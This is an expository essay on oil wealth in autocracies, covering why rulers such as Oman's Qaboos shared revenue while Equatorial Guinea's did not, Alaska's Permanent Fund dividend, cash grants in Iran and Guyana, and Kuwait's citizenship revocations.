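Citizens may also feel that the oil is already theirs. Iraq's 2005 constitution states that the country's oil wealth belongs to the Iraqi people, and an Iraqi who takes this literally has as much reason as any taxpayer to resent a corrupt minister. Paler's results suggest that such a belief could matter, because the taxed villagers' interest in the budget seemed to come from a sense of ownership, which people can have without paying taxes. But citizens can't withhold oil that the state controls, so a strong sense of ownership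 may leave them angry but with little leverage beyond voting, striking or rioting.

### Taxes without representation

Many people in history have paid heavy taxes without having a say in government. Russian peasants paid Peter the Great's poll tax from the 1720s until the 1880s, but Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906. Olson's warlord, Feng, also taxed his territory heavily without the consent of its people.

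Such cases refute the idea that taxation by itself leads to representation, but they are consistent with Bates and Lien's version. For most of that period many Russian peasants were serfs, legally tied to a landowner's estate, so they could hardly take their labor elsewhere. A ruler needs taxpayers' consent only if collecting without it would be worse for him than making concessions. If he has enough soldiers and the taxpayers have nowhere to go, he can take the money by force, so paying taxes gives leverage only to people who can realistically stop paying.

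Several Gulf monarchies have recently introduced a value-added tax, which is a tax on purchases, and in June 2023 the United Arab Emirates began charging companies a 9% tax on profits. None of these governments gave taxpayers control of the budget in return. This might look like good evidence against the rentier theorists, who expect new taxes to bring new demands.

The taxes are still small, however. Daoud cites International Monetary Fund calculations that they amount to less than 5% of GDP in the Gulf, compared with about 25% in advanced economies and more than 15% in emerging markets. A government that raises so little from taxes could survive a tax strike as long as it could still sell oil. Rulers have been cautious about imposing even these taxes. Kuwait and Qatar held back from the value-added tax that the Gulf states had planned for the whole region.

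The rulers have presented the taxes as a way to get money from foreigners. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia said the taxes would recover cash from foreign residents that the government could spend on schools, healthcare or citizens' salaries. Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices for expatriates but not for citizens. Citizens who believe that foreigners are paying have little reason to feel like taxpayers, and the foreigners have no political rights they could use to demand anything.

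The care these rulers take over who seems to be paying taxes suggests that they believe, as rentier theorists do, that taxes have political effects. But it doesn't show that the belief is correct. A better test would be a Gulf government that got much of its revenue from an income tax on its own citizens, and none does.

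## Why some oil rulers shared the money and others kept it

Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when an autocrat took power in each. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 until his death in 2020, and Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979. By Eibl and Hertog's figures, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Infant mortality leaves out deaths after the first birthday, so the gap would be at least as wide if both countries were measured the same way.

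Oman had a head start because it found oil in the mid-1960s, while Equatorial Guinea found it only in the early 1990s. But Equatorial Guinea's record since then is poor. Human Rights Watch (2009) reported that GDP had grown by more than 5,000% since the discovery without substantially improving the living standards of its 500,000 people. In 2008 and 2011, the years with available data, the government spent only 2 to 3% of its budget on health and education and around 80% on large infrastructure projects, according to Human Rights Watch's *Equatorial Guinea Oil Wealth Squandered and Stolen* (2017). It later began building a new administrative capital, Oyala, in the jungle. Human Rights Watch's *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that Oyala would take half of the 2016 national budget.

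A lack of growth can't explain the difference either. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith 2013) used synthetic control, which compares a country with a weighted mix of similar countries that did not find oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both became significantly richer than their comparison groups. The estimate for Oman is rough because its comparison group consisted entirely of Egypt, but nobody doubts that both countries received the money.

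### Oman before and after the coup

Eibl and Hertog reconstructed Oman's change in policy largely from British diplomatic records, including confidential reports of conversations with its rulers. When Oman found oil, most of its people couldn't read and it had almost no infrastructure. Sultan Said bin Taimur, Qaboos's father, was obsessed with staying out of debt. He had started a few health and education projects but typically stalled them, which annoyed his British advisers.

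In 1965 a leftist and nationalist insurgency began in Dhofar, in southern Oman. The rebels' main complaint was that Oman remained undeveloped while oil money came in and living standards rose in neighboring countries. Hunger and oppression motivated ordinary fighters more than Marxist ideas did. In 1968 the movement became openly Marxist and announced that it would liberate the whole country, along with other sheikhdoms in the region, which turned a regional revolt into a threat to the central government.

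Said still spent little on development. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He believed schools would speed up the rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." But the interior minister thought the country needed to develop much faster, and Qaboos complained in private that his father was cut off from the people.

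A second revolutionary group emerged in 1969 and organized discontented young Omanis across the country. By the end of that year, the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971. In 1970 the group attacked the armed forces in mainland Oman, outside Dhofar. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

Within days of taking power, Sultan Qaboos ordered schools, health facilities and water distribution. Government spending rose from 20.6 million rials to 46 million by 1971 and by another 70% in 1972. The country had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics grew from 13 to 29. Oil let him build an army at the same time. By 1975, after a steep rise in oil prices, the budget had passed 500 million rials, and Qaboos gave 45% of it to defense and security, nearly five times the government's total spending in 1971.

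British diplomats reported as early as 1970 that the beginnings of civilian government were winning Dhofaris back and splitting the rebels. By 1976 the insurgency was over. It is hard to know how much schools and clinics contributed, because the army had also become much stronger and Iran had been helping it since late 1972.

Said doesn't fit well with the theory that threatened rulers share. He had oil money and for two years faced a revolutionary movement with national aims, but he spent almost nothing on his people. He feared educated citizens, as the formal modelers would expect. The threat brought welfare to Oman only because it led to Said's replacement by his son Qaboos. Both men seem to have wanted to keep the throne, but they disagreed about whether schools would help.

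The welfare program might also have been Britain's idea rather than the sultan's, since Oman had a protectorate treaty with Britain until 1971 and senior British advisers remained influential afterwards. The records suggest that it was at least partly his. Qaboos repeatedly asked for development projects and told the British that developing the country quickly was important for its stability. The diplomats had little reason to flatter him in confidential reports, and they had complained freely about his father.

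Eibl and Hertog found a similar sequence in the other Gulf monarchies, where Arab nationalists and leftists organized against the ruling families in the 1950s and 1960s. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Shakhbut was reluctant to spend his oil money, and in 1966 his brother Zayed replaced him, again with British support, and began a rapid development program. Dubai's ruler privately described development as a way to prevent revolution. In Saudi Arabia, which had no British protector, Crown Prince Faisal promised both welfare and political reform in 1962 but delivered only the welfare.

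### A test across countries

The Gulf alone isn't a fair test of the theory, because all of its oil monarchies faced such movements sooner or later, which leaves no unthreatened one for comparison. Eibl and Hertog therefore looked at countries around the world from 1950 onward.

Eibl and Hertog took their measure of threat from the Varieties of Democracy dataset, which scores "anti-system movements" in each country from 0 to 4. These movements have a mass base and want to change the political system fundamentally. Eibl and Hertog counted a country as threatened once its score reached 3, which indicates a substantial threat to the regime, and in every later year. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as center-seeking, and movements for independence or autonomy as separatist. A riot, strike or palace plot wouldn't count. Countries also had a civil war in only 14% of the years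 in which they faced one of these threats.

Eibl and Hertog counted a country as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents and had begun producing oil before 2000. Government spending records are too patchy for a global comparison, so they measured results instead, using how equally people could get basic healthcare and education and what share of children enrolled in primary and secondary school.

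Their main method is a generalized form of synthetic control that can handle many countries threatened at different times. It assumes that an outcome in a given country and year follows this equation:

*Y* = *δT* + *βx* + *λf* + *ε*

*Y* is the outcome, such as secondary enrollment. *T* is 0 before the threat begins and 1 afterwards, so *δ* is the effect of the threat. *x* is a set of measured conditions, such as war and urbanization, and *β* is their effect. *f* is a set of trends that many countries share, *λ* is how strongly this country follows them, and *ε* is whatever the other terms don't explain. Eibl and Hertog estimated the shared trends from unthreatened countries, then used the years before each threat to estimate how strongly the threatened country followed them. From this they projected what would have happened there without the threat.

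In a made-up example, enrollment in unthreatened countries rises by 10 percentage points over 15 years. The threatened country had previously improved at half their pace, so without the threat we would expect its enrollment to rise by 5 points. If it rises by 20, the estimated effect of the threat is 15 points.

The study found that in the 15 years after a center-seeking threat began, secondary enrollment in oil-rich countries was about 15 percentage points higher than in comparable oil states without such a threat. Access to healthcare and education also became more equal. Most of these effects took a few years to appear, perhaps because the conflict disrupted services at first. The evidence on primary enrollment was mixed, but many countries already had nearly all their young children in school, which left little room to improve.

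Eibl and Hertog found no such broad improvement in any other group:

| | Center-seeking threat | Separatist threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Oil-rich countries** | Better on most measures, especially secondary enrollment | Mixed |
| **Countries without much oil** | Mixed | Mostly worse, but from very few cases |

Eibl and Hertog had not expected separatists to prompt more welfare, and governments often withdraw services from a rebellious region as punishment.

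As a check, Eibl and Hertog used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in threatened countries with the change in others over the same period. Instead of using the $500 cutoff, they let the effect of a threat vary with oil income. A center-seeking threat was again associated with better access to healthcare and education and higher secondary enrollment only where oil income was high. The main findings also held when they left out the Middle East and North Africa, and when they looked only at governments that didn't rely on foreign support. Britain's influence in Oman therefore doesn't seem to explain the wider pattern.

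The effect appeared for leftist center-seeking movements, which were the most common, but not for religious and fascist ones taken together. Leftists are more likely to demand redistribution, so a ruler can undercut them by providing some. Religious revolutionaries may want something that public services can't provide. There were few religious or fascist cases, and Eibl and Hertog were reluctant to draw a firm conclusion from them.

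The effect also disappeared when income from other minerals or from foreign aid was used in place of oil income. The reason is probably scale, because mineral and aid income per person is usually much smaller than oil income and may not be enough to pay for both soldiers and schools. Something about oil itself could also be special, and the data vary too little for the test to separate the two explanations.

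### What the test can't settle

Countries don't face revolutionary movements at random. Bad schools and clinics may help cause them, as they did in Oman, and a country with three schools has more room to improve than one with three thousand. Eibl and Hertog reply that their method compares countries that were on similar paths before the threat arose. They also point out that if worsening services had caused the threat, a government would have to reverse the decline before any improvement showed up. These are reasonable answers, but a government that attracts a strong leftist movement may still differ from others in ways nobody has measured.

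Equatorial Guinea illustrates the difficulty. Obiang may have kept the money because no mass movement threatened him, but he and his uncle may have prevented one from forming. The best-known threats to him have come from plotters, including the foreign mercenaries behind a failed coup in 2004, and from separatists on the island of Bioko. Neither would give him much reason to build clinics, so his neglect fits the theory's prediction. But his uncle and predecessor, Francisco Macías Nguema, had killed or driven into exile a large share of the population, and Obiang's own security forces have left little room for an opposition to organize. Eibl and Hertog found that repression generally rose after a threat appeared, including where welfare improved.

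They also did not test whether unthreatened oil rulers give their people less than rulers without oil do. They compared threatened oil states with unthreatened ones. An unthreatened oil ruler could provide less than a threatened one and still provide more than the government of a poor country without oil. Testing this would require knowing oil's average effect on health and schooling, and researchers disagree about that.

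### Oil's average effect on health and schooling

Most studies have found that oil does harm. Ji Yeon Hong found in *Does Oil Hinder Social Spending?* (2017) that oil reduced spending on health and education in dictatorships. Wigley found in *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011* (2017) that, among 167 countries, those with little oil did better at reducing deaths among children under five. Wigley's explanation, which is close to Olson's logic, is that a government living on oil has less financial interest in healthy citizens.

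Other studies, such as Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui's *Oil, Growth, and Health* (2013), have found the opposite. In *Curse or Blessing?* (2010), Pineda and Rodriguez found that countries with more natural resources improved more between 1970 and 2005 on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. The improvement came mainly from health and education and was considerably smaller in Latin America.

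Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat GDP. Most of the studies that found harm compared countries with the same GDP per person, because richer countries usually have healthier and better-educated people. But oil itself raises GDP, sometimes enormously, which makes the comparison misleading.

A hypothetical country has a GDP of $2,000 per person and child mortality of 100 per thousand. It finds oil, GDP per person rises to $10,000, and the government spends enough of the money to reduce child mortality to 60. Another country reached $10,000 through decades of manufacturing and has child mortality of 20. A study that controls for GDP compares these two countries and associates oil with 40 extra deaths per thousand. But if the first country's child mortality would have stayed at 100 without oil, the oil prevented 40 deaths per thousand.

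Comparing the country with its poorer self shows whether oil left people better off. The misleading comparison, with the richer manufacturing country, is reasonably useful for judging whether the ruler was generous, because that depends on how much he did with the money available. It is an imperfect standard, since GDP also includes oil profits that go to foreign companies. In the example, the ruler improved his people's lives but did much less than he could have, so the two camps could both be partly right.

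Eibl and Hertog's main models also control for GDP, although they criticize the practice. The control probably matters less here because they compare oil states with other oil states, whose GDP is inflated in the same way. Their results were broadly the same without it.

Smith avoided the problem by studying 17 countries that had produced almost no oil or other valuable minerals in 1950 and later became resource-rich. All found oil or gas except Botswana, which found diamonds. On average, they ended up with more education and lower infant mortality, but less democracy, than countries in the same region that stayed resource-poor. Developing countries accounted for most of these effects. The sample excludes the Emirates and older producers such as Saudi Arabia, so the result doesn't depend on the most famous Gulf welfare states.

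In *Short-term effects of national-level natural resource rents on life expectancy* (2021), Lyatuu, Loss and colleagues used changes in world commodity prices to estimate the effect of resource income. No single government usually controls these prices, so they are less likely to reflect how well a country is run. They found that higher resource income raised life expectancy. By contrast, *Oil discoveries and gender inequality* links giant oil discoveries in a panel of 136 countries between 1951 and 2010 to higher infant mortality and lower life expectancy. How studies treat GDP probably explains part of the disagreement, but the average effect remains uncertain even in studies that follow countries before and after their resources change.

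An average may not be very useful here anyway. If Oman and Equatorial Guinea were the only two oil states, the average of their results would describe neither. Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, argues that oil income affects politics through many channels, and that its effect depends so heavily on circumstances that laws covering every country are unlikely to exist. Herb recommends careful case studies instead. But Oman alone could support several explanations, so a rough global test is still useful alongside case studies.

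Besides the type of threat, how long a ruler expects to stay in power may matter. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021) compares nondemocratic countries and finds evidence that oil does the most harm where leaders don't expect to last long. Such leaders have reason to spend on the supporters they need now and neglect services that take years to bring any benefit. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit Oman or Equatorial Guinea very well. Qaboos began building schools when many observers thought the monarchy might fall within a year or two. Obiang had been in power for more than a decade when the oil arrived, and he still neglected health and education, although he may have expected a coup at any time.

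Rulers may also differ in what they spend money on. In *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, Endrikat (2017) found that autocracies that depended on natural resources spent less on education, and perhaps somewhat more on social protection, such as pensions and benefits. A ruler who shared Said's fear of educated citizens would find pensions safer than schools. Judging oil rulers only by their spending on schools could therefore make some look less generous than they are.

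### Conviction, family and nation-building

A ruler may have reasons to share besides fear of revolution. Qaboos was already criticizing his father's indifference in 1966, two years before the Dhofar rebels announced national aims. He may have believed that a sultan owed his people schools, and the threat of revolution may have given him the opportunity to act on it. British diplomats recorded what he told them about stability, but a ruler asking a foreign power for help would naturally bring that up.

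Family politics also played a part. In Oman a son deposed his father, in Abu Dhabi one brother deposed another, and in Qatar a cousin deposed the ruler in 1972. A ruler who has just deposed a relative needs to show that he is an improvement, which is easy if the relative was miserly. In Saudi Arabia, King Saud and his half-brother Faisal competed for power around 1960 by outbidding each other with promises of welfare. A palace rival can therefore give a ruler a reason to spend on welfare, if the rival is trying to win over the public. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that family rivalry may have influenced Qaboos's policies. But the Saudi princes made their promises while Arab nationalists were plotting against the monarchy, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the family quarrel from that of the outside threat.

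In *Seeing Like an Autocrat* (2015), political scientist Calvert Jones objected to deducing rulers' motives from what would keep them in power. Jones went to the United Arab Emirates to study those motives directly. She regularly interviewed a ruling monarch and listened to the jokes and stories that members of the elite told in private. Many of the stories were about time they had spent in the West when they were young. They had come home with simplified ideas of how modern, productive people behave and where their own society fell short. Years later, these memories led them to favor Western-style programs to reshape citizens' character, even though the programs carried political risks.

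This is unusually direct evidence that an autocrat may spend money for reasons other than survival. Rulers have an obvious reason to present themselves as idealists to a visiting researcher, though jokes and stories are harder to stage than speeches. A more serious limitation is that Jones studied rulers who were already secure and whose citizens already had generous benefits. Madawi Al-Rasheed, reviewing a later book by Jones, describes how the rulers' idea of a good citizen changed from a passive recipient of welfare in the 1970s to an active participant. Conviction may explain much of what the Emirates' rulers wanted from their schools by the time Jones studied them. His research is weaker evidence about why their predecessors began paying for schools, when revolutionary movements were active across the region.

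Oman offers a partial test of whether fear or conviction kept a ruler spending. Its leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government went on providing generous services for decades. Qaboos may have wanted to share the wealth all along. Eibl and Hertog would point instead to the risk of cutting welfare programs once they exist. Continued spending fits both explanations. They would lead to different predictions for a ruler who has never faced a threat and has no programs to protect, because fear would give him no reason to share and he would do so only if he wanted to.

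## What form the sharing took, who was left out, and how easily it was withdrawn

Oman kept running its schools and clinics after the rebels had gone, but ordinary Omanis had no practical way to make it do so. Oil governments have shared their wealth through public jobs, cheap fuel, free services, cash and savings funds. How secure people's share is depends partly on which form it takes, because the forms differ in who can stop them and in what people can do if that happens.

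### Jobs, cheap fuel and free services

Iraq relies heavily on government jobs to share its oil income. The government employs about 40% of the workforce and pays twice as much as private employers do, according to Daoud, who considers the payroll a blunt way to distribute the money because it buys little productive work. But the payroll is politically useful, because whoever controls hiring can choose relatives and party members and pass over troublemakers. Someone who earns $800 a month at a ministry might earn $400 elsewhere, so an employee who offends a superior could lose half of their family's income.

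A payroll this large also constrains the government. It must pay salaries every month whatever the oil price, and 40% of the workforce is too many people to anger at once. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, Iraq borrowed heavily and paid some salaries weeks late, but it didn't carry out mass layoffs. The government and its employees depend on each other, but the government has the advantage of being able to single out individual employees.

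With a fuel subsidy, the ruler sets the price below what the fuel would fetch abroad, and anyone who fills a tank gets a share. He can't easily deny it to a single critic, but people with big cars and large air-conditioned houses get the most. He can also end the subsidy overnight, and drivers usually have no legal claim to cheap fuel. Their main protection is that they all notice the price rise at once and can protest together. Ecuador ended its fuel subsidies in October 2019 and brought them back after less than two weeks of protests.

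Schools and clinics take longer to withdraw because the buildings and staff are already there, though a ruler can let them decay by not paying for repairs or medicine. A savings fund usually pays nobody directly. It protects citizens only if the ruler can't spend it as he likes, so it matters that Norway's fund is accountable to an elected parliament.

| Form | Who controls it | Can the ruler cut off one critic? | What people can do if it stops |
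|---|---|---|---|
| Public job | Whoever does the hiring | Yes | Strike, or take worse-paid private work |
| Fuel subsidy | Whoever sets the price | Not easily | Protest together |
| Free school or clinic | Whoever sets the budget | Sometimes | Protest, or pay for a private one |
| Cash by decree | The ruler | Yes, by changing the list of recipients | Protest |
| Cash under a law | The legislature | Not legally | Sue or vote, where courts and elections work |
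| Savings fund | Whoever can authorize withdrawals | It rarely pays individuals | Sue, if the law protects the fund |

A public employee who speaks up for a colleague may put their own job at risk, which keeps each employee individually dependent on the ruler. A legal entitlement can instead turn its recipients into a group with a shared interest that politicians have to take into account. If everyone is due the same payment under a published rule, they can all work out what the government owes them and notice when it pays less, and none of them has to fear losing the payment for complaining. They still need courts or elections to do anything about a shortfall, and even with both they may not get the full amount.

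### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has competitive elections and independent courts, so it is a good place to see how well an oil payment lasts under favorable conditions.

In 1969 Alaska raised $900 million from a single sale of drilling leases, more than its whole budget at the time, and spent the money lavishly (Kaznacheev, *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth*, 2026). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of oil royalties and certain other mineral revenue into a new Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but can't spend it without amending the constitution again. By September 2025 the fund held $83 billion (Fortune, 2025).

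Alaska pays residents, including children, a yearly dividend out of what the fund earns. The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived there longer, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Since 1982 all eligible residents have received the same amount.

A state law sets out how to calculate it. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) describes three steps, which come to:

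dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (the fund's net income over the last five years) ÷ (number of eligible residents)

Taking 21% of five years' income gives roughly one average year's income, so a single good or bad year doesn't change the payment much. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, for example, 21% would be $4.2 billion. Half of that, $2.1 billion, would go to dividends, and 600,000 residents would get $3,500 each.

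For more than three decades the state generally followed the formula. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each resident got $1,022. One current and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the money to go to residents without a yearly vote or the risk of a veto. The court ruled against them. It held that the constitution protects the money going into the fund, but that spending the fund's income requires an ordinary appropriation, which the governor can veto. The formula is still law, but Alaskans cannot use the courts to make the state pay what it prescribes.

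In 2018 legislators adopted a rule that moves about 5% of the fund's average value into the state budget each year, and they decide how much of that money to pay out as dividends. Kaznacheev, who admires the dividend, objects that this brought political discretion back into a system designed to keep it out. The dividend now competes directly with schools and police for funding. In recent years the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000.

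The 2026 dividend changed many times before anyone received it. Governor Mike Dunleavy's proposed budget followed the formula, which would have paid about $3,650 per person and cost $2.4 billion, almost half of what the state planned to spend on running all its agencies (figures from Legislative Finance Division, *A Frank Budget Conversation*, 2026). In February the House Finance Committee adopted a first draft of the budget with no dividend (KMXT, *The Alaska House’s draft budget has no PFD*, 2026). By April the same committee had voted for about $3,800, which depended on three-quarters of each chamber agreeing to take $1.4 billion from the state's main reserve (KYUK, *House committee OKs $3,800 dividend that would spend half of state savings*, 2026).

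The full House then passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend, which the Senate cut to $1,000. A joint committee settled on $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment, according to Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. The state counted nearly 600,000 eligible people, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). They got about a third of what the formula would have given them, even though war in the Gulf had pushed up oil prices.

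Supporters of the full dividend argued that cutting it is an unfair way to balance a budget. Neal Foster, a Democrat who represents rural communities, asked why low- and middle-income Alaskans should lose money while the state asked nothing of high earners or oil companies. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, cites the economist Matthew Berman, who called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A loss of $2,450 is a tenth of income for someone who earns $24,500 but only a hundredth for someone who earns $245,000. Opponents replied that the full payment would use up about half of the reserve in a year of high oil prices, when the state should be saving. The compromise budget also added $144 million for education, which benefits many of the same families.

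Support for the dividend has been strong enough to keep a payment going every year since 1982, but since 2016 it hasn't been strong enough to secure the amount set by law. Kaznacheev reports that people often call the dividend "the third rail of Alaskan politics", meaning that a politician who touches it won't survive, which seems too strong. Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise to restore full dividends, so the issue clearly moves voters, but the legislature never gave him one. The House committee's plan to pay nothing didn't last either. The fund itself has been much safer, because spending its principal would take a constitutional amendment.

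### Cash in Iran and Guyana

Iran replaced subsidies with cash payments. In December 2010 it sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. There was little popular resistance, partly because nearly every household received the money.

The payment was a fixed number of rials, however, so inflation reduced its value every year without a vote to cut it. A government can withdraw such a payment just by not raising it. In January 2026, during nationwide protests over the economy, the government announced a new monthly credit of 10 million rials per person. That was 22 times the original payment in rials but only about $7 at the market exchange rate. The dollar comparison exaggerates the loss, since many things cost less in Iran than abroad.

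Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019 and holds competitive elections, announced a cash grant in October 2024. The government first offered 200,000 Guyanese dollars per household, then changed this within days to 100,000 (about $480) for each adult citizen. It could change the grant so quickly because no formula determined the amount. Guyanese who thought the grant too small therefore had no legally prescribed figure to compare it with, as Alaskans do. An election was less than a year away, which may have made the government more attentive to complaints.

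### Why a small share can be worse than none

*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) models a government that passes on part of an oil windfall to its people. In this model, transferring a large share can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it.

For example, suppose a government receives 100 in oil income. Its opponents would have an even chance of seizing all of it if they fought, but weapons cost 5 and they have no money. If the government gives them nothing, they can't fight. If it gives them 5, they buy weapons and fight, because an even chance at 100 is worth 50 to them. If it gives them 60, they don't fight, because they would be risking 60 for something worth 50.

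In Cordella and Onder's model, direct payments to people do most to prevent conflict, while payments to regional governments allow the highest consumption. But when the time comes, the government may not want to make the transfer that looked best in advance, so people have little reason to rely on it. Some of the transfers that a government would still want to make prevent conflict by strengthening a repressive regime. The model has little relevance to Alaska, where legislators fight over dividends in committee. It is more relevant to a ruler who faces armed opponents and thinks a token payment will calm them.

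### Citizens and everyone else

Gulf states reserve most of their generous benefits for citizens. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, by most estimates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Nearly everyone else is a migrant worker or a migrant's relative. Many migrants send much of their wages home, so some oil income reaches poor families in South Asia and elsewhere. But this income is payment for work, and migrants usually have to leave when their jobs end.

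Excluding migrants makes it much cheaper for a ruler to be generous to citizens. In a hypothetical country with three million residents, 300,000 of them citizens, a ruler with $6 billion to share could give every resident $2,000 or every citizen $20,000. If he fears opposition only from citizens, he has an obvious reason to pay only them. Citizens then have a reason to oppose naturalizing migrants, because each new citizen would reduce their share.

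A ruler can also turn citizens into non-citizens. Kuwait has taken citizenship from more than 50,000 people since September 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026). The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Regression of rights escalates amid wide ongoing campaign of stripping of nationalities* gives an estimate of more than 69,000 people directly affected since March 2024, most of them foreign-born wives.

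The number of people who have lost Kuwaiti citizenship is hard to establish. Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile* reports that the government stopped announcing regular totals in September 2025. Many people also hold citizenship through a husband, parent or grandparent who has lost it. *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026), by the human rights group ADHRB, cites a Kuwaiti academic's estimate that 250,000 to 300,000 people could be affected if these dependents are counted. That would be nearly one Kuwaiti in five.

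Kuwait was still withdrawing citizenship in late 2026. In October it revoked the citizenship of 415 people, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). On December 6 it published a decision stripping another 33 people of citizenship, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026).

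People who lose their Kuwaiti citizenship can also lose their passports, public services and government jobs. They have few ways to challenge the decision, because the emir suspended parliament in May 2024 and a decree published in 2026 sharply restricts the courts' power to review nationality decisions. The government says it is protecting national identity and tightening control over who holds citizenship, according to a September statement from the Gulf Centre for Human Rights (2026).

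New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate* describes the campaign as a political effort to return Kuwait to the period before 1990, so saving money may not be the main motive. It also reports that the government stopped its weekly announcements when the Iran war began in February 2026 and softened its rhetoric as missiles fell on the country. Within days of the ceasefire, the government revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people. The rulers may have treated people better during the war because they needed national unity, though officials may simply have had more urgent work.

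Whatever the motive, a ruler who controls citizenship can take away people's benefits by revoking their citizenship, without repealing any welfare program. The remaining citizens keep their benefits, so they have less reason to protest than if their own had been cut.

People in other countries have also received some oil money, mostly through their governments. Gulf states provided about 13.5% of the world's foreign aid between 1974 and 1994, according to *The Political Transfer Problem* (Ahmed, Schwab and Werker, 2020). Between 2011 and 2022, Egypt received $48 billion from the Gulf and Jordan $9 billion, according to figures Daoud cites. These are large sums for a finance ministry, but Egypt has roughly 100 million people, so it received about $40 per person per year.

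Ahmed and his coauthors examined the political effects of three kinds of foreign transfer that rose and fell with the oil price: aid to Muslim-majority countries without oil, bank loans of oil money to Latin America, and Soviet trade subsidies to Eastern Europe. After the transfers shrank in the 1980s, Latin America and Eastern Europe became more democratic, while the Muslim-majority countries became more likely to have civil wars. Ahmed and his coauthors attribute the difference to how evenly each country's institutions shared resources beforehand. The Cold War ended at about the same time, and although they adjusted for it statistically, the adjustment may not have been enough. Either way, the donors could end the transfers without having to face the people who lost them.

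### What rulers cut when revenue fell

Around 2010, American companies began extracting large amounts of oil from shale, and partly as a result, the world oil price fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2015. Oil exporters elsewhere hadn't caused the shale boom, so the price fall is a reasonable test of what rulers do when they have less to share.

Baehr (2026), in *Energy Transitions and Political Transformation*, used difference-in-differences to compare governments that were exposed to the boom with others. When the oil money ran short, the exposed governments made narrow reforms that protected public goods and made it harder for private interests to capture public money. Baehr found neither a broad political opening nor a general cut in public goods, although rulers who had been buying acquiescence with oil money might have had to offer political rights or might have closed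 clinics.

Baehr argues that these rulers feared mass opposition and protected the services most people used, at the expense of insiders. This fits Eibl and Hertog's view that welfare programs last because cutting them is dangerous. It also suggests that the effects of oil wealth don't simply reverse when the wealth shrinks. But a government with savings can get through several years of low revenue, so Baehr's study is weaker evidence about what would happen if the money ran out for good. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines falling oil production rather than revenue lost to a rival's boom, and its title states its conclusion.

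Citizens' preferences may explain why governments protect public goods. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) describes two survey experiments that made Qataris choose between competing kinds of subsidy and state spending. This is more informative than asking whether they like each benefit, because most people would say yes to all of them. The choices produced a clear ranking, with public goods that everyone can use above private favors. A ruler with less money could therefore lose less support by cutting favors than by cutting hospitals. However, the surveys measured only stated preferences, and Qataris are rich enough that they may react differently from Iraqis to losing a salary.

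By 2019, at least nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa had cut subsidies by raising fuel and electricity prices, some of which hadn't changed in more than 50 years, according to Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019). The rulers seem to have had more freedom to do this than rentier theorists had expected. Those theorists had tended to treat cheap energy as part of a bargain that rulers couldn't break without offering something political in return.

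Saudi Arabia's cuts suggest that a ruler's freedom to withdraw benefits has limits. The government raised gasoline prices at the end of 2015 and kept them up. In September 2016 it canceled many bonuses and allowances for state employees, who make up a large share of working Saudi citizens. Seven months later, after calls for protests had circulated online, the king restored the bonuses and allowances. Before introducing a 5% value-added tax and raising gasoline prices again in January 2018, the government started monthly cash payments to help poorer and middle-income citizens with the higher costs. The king then added an allowance of 1,000 riyals a month (about $270) for state employees.

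When oil prices collapsed again in 2020, the government stopped paying that allowance in June and tripled the value-added tax to 15% in July. This time it didn't reverse the measures.

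## Repression, soldiers and the ruler's inner circle

In February and March 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion in new spending. It included housing and bonuses for state employees, but also 60,000 new jobs at the Interior Ministry, which ran the police. A ruler with that much money can pay for both welfare and force. It is harder to establish whether oil rulers generally use more force than others, partly because governments hide what they do to opponents, and partly because there is little to record when a threat stops opponents from acting.

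### Abuse, censorship and policing

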